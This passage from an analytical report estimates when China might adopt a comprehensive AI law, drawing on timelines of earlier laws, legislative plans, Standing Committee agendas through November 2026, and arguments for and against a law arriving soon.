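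The table counts months from the release of the first of these plans to name each law.

| Law | First plan entry | Published draft | First reading | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | September 2018 | 22 months (July 2020) | 22 months (June 2020) | 33 months (June 2021) |
| Personal Information Protection Law | September 2018 | 25 months (October 2020) | 25 months (October 2020) | 35 months (August 2021) |
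| Private Economy Promotion Law | May 2024 | 5 months (October 2024) | 7 months (December 2024) | 12 months (April 2025) |

The private economy law moved so fast because China's leaders wanted it. After the Party plenum called for it in July 2024, the leadership's annual economic conference that December demanded that lawmakers finish it, Vice Minister Wang Zhenjiang said at the press conference published by the State Council Information Office.

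A bill can stall even after it reaches the legislature. By May 2026, the Financial Stability Law had been under review for at least 32 months without a vote. It was already under review when the five-year list came out in September 2023. The Standing Committee scheduled it for June 2024 and then for August 2025, but in May 2026 officials still counted it among the laws to be written, GMT8 Press reported.

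### What the range means for AI

The three laws that passed took 5 to 25 months to reach a published draft and 12 to 35 months to reach adoption. Adding those figures to a starting date gives a rough forecast for the AI law. Counting from 11 May 2026, for example, it would be adopted between May 2027 and April 2029.

The difficulty is choosing the starting date, because no bill has a title in the current plans.

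| Starting date | Published draft | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, when the State Council named the bill | November 2023 to July 2025 | June 2024 to May 2026 |
| May 2026, when it promised comprehensive legislation | October 2026 to June 2028 | May 2027 to April 2029 |
| May 2027, if the next plan names a bill | October 2027 to June 2029 | May 2028 to April 2030 |

The method fails when tested with a June 2023 start. It predicts a law by May 2026 at the latest, but China had not even published a draft by then. The quickest forecast from May 2026 is already failing too, since October has passed without a draft.

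Three cases are very few, and they are not really independent. The two data laws came from the same list and went through the same legislature in the same months, so they amount to little more than one observation. All three laws also passed, and a sample of only successes makes any bill look likely to succeed.

The 34 preparatory bills of June 2023 are a fairer sample, because nobody chose them for how they turned out. By spring 2025, the plans of the State Council and the Standing Committee showed them in these positions:

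- Six were under review or had already passed, including the amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law.
- Twelve were due to reach the legislature that year.
- Thirteen were still in preparation, including the Telecommunications Law.
- Three were in neither plan: the AI law, the Pharmacists Law, and an amendment to the law on animal and plant quarantine.

The last two had places on the five-year list. The AI law was the only one of the 34 without a place on it, which suggests that it started with less support in the legislature than the others.

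Even the bills that kept their places often took years. The National Development Planning Law passed after 33 months. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law took almost 39 months to reach a first reading, and the Telecommunications Law was still in preparation in 2026. Based on this record, if the State Council names an AI bill in May 2027, lawmakers would most likely pass it in 2029 or 2030. A law before the end of 2027 is possible only if the leadership pushes for it as hard as it pushed for the private economy law.

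A bill still pending when the Standing Committee's term ends in 2028 could carry over to the next committee. The committee elected in 2023 took over 17 bills from its predecessor.

### The agendas of late 2026

The Standing Committee met from 2 to 6 November 2026. Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026) lists ten legislative items on the proposed agenda, and none is an AI bill. Six were already under review, including the Financial Law and a law on state-owned assets. The four new items were amendments to the Criminal Procedure Law, revisions of the renewable energy and tax collection laws, and a package amending 15 laws.

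Xinhua reported that lawmakers passed five of the ten items, including the laws on cross-border corruption and public-interest litigation. Those two laws passed 38 months after they were put on the five-year list in September 2023. The other five items will probably return to later sessions, leaving less time for any AI bill.

Lawmakers can amend several existing laws at once, which is quicker than passing a new statute. The State Council submitted the package of 15 amendments to this session, and the Standing Committee passed it within the same five days. The government could add AI provisions to the copyright, product quality and cybersecurity laws in the same way, provided that the provisions were narrow and few people objected.

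The Ministry of Justice's progress report points in the same direction. On 16 September, Vice Minister Li Mingzheng said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects so far in 2026 (齐, 2026, *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*). Li named five, including the Financial Law, the road traffic bill and a regulation on chip layouts, and none was about AI. This is weak evidence, since Li left 32 projects unnamed and the ministry could still be working on an AI text. But by mid-September the ministry had evidently not finished an AI bill that it wanted to announce.

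### Reasons to expect a law

News reports in May 2026 were optimistic. Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, wrote that China had confirmed for the first time that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law" on AI. Industry insiders told her that the country now had enough practical experience. But the State Council had used a broader phrase, and it had already named a draft AI law in 2023.

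The Financial Law gives optimists a much better argument. It is a broad law for a field that already had many statutes and several regulators, and it went from a research topic to a bill under review in a little over two years. In its plan for 2024, the Standing Committee called for research on a "comprehensive law on finance" in the same sentence as AI, without a bill title for either. A year later the Financial Law was a numbered bill due for a first review. By September 2026 the State Council had sent a draft to the legislature, and in November the Standing Committee considered it again.

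That sentence also covered internet governance, the subject of the CAC's draft cyberbullying law. So officials have not necessarily shelved a subject that appears at the end of the preparatory tier. AI has now been listed there longer than finance was, but the government has also begun to talk about it with more urgency.

### Reasons for doubt

According to NPC Observer (2024), most of the titled bills in the preparatory tier will probably become law eventually. That tier has no titled AI bill, so this expectation does not clearly apply to an AI law. Wei wrote in February 2026 that the latest reports from the NPC's committees offered "no meaningful updates" on deputies' proposals for an AI law.

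The government could also keep all its 2026 promises without a comprehensive AI law, through a State Council regulation, the road traffic bill and a package of amendments. Wang Hongyu's "tailored approach", reported by MLex, fits this outcome well. So does the Cybersecurity Law amendment, the only AI legislation the Standing Committee has passed since the State Council named the bill in 2023.

The record so far gives more reason to doubt that a law will come soon than to doubt that it will come at all. Officials have raised the subject every year since 2023, and the NDRC's use of the title "AI Law" in July 2026 would be odd if the government had decided against one. But no public document shows the leadership demanding the law by name, and such a demand is what made the private economy law move so quickly.

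Two regular events could change this. A call to pass an AI law at the leadership's economic conference, held each December, would be the strongest signal yet. The Council of Chairpersons approved each of the last three yearly plans in principle in December, though the public saw them only the following May. If the 2027 plans give the AI law a title and name a body to draft it, the bill will be further along than it was in 2023, when it had a title but no named drafter.
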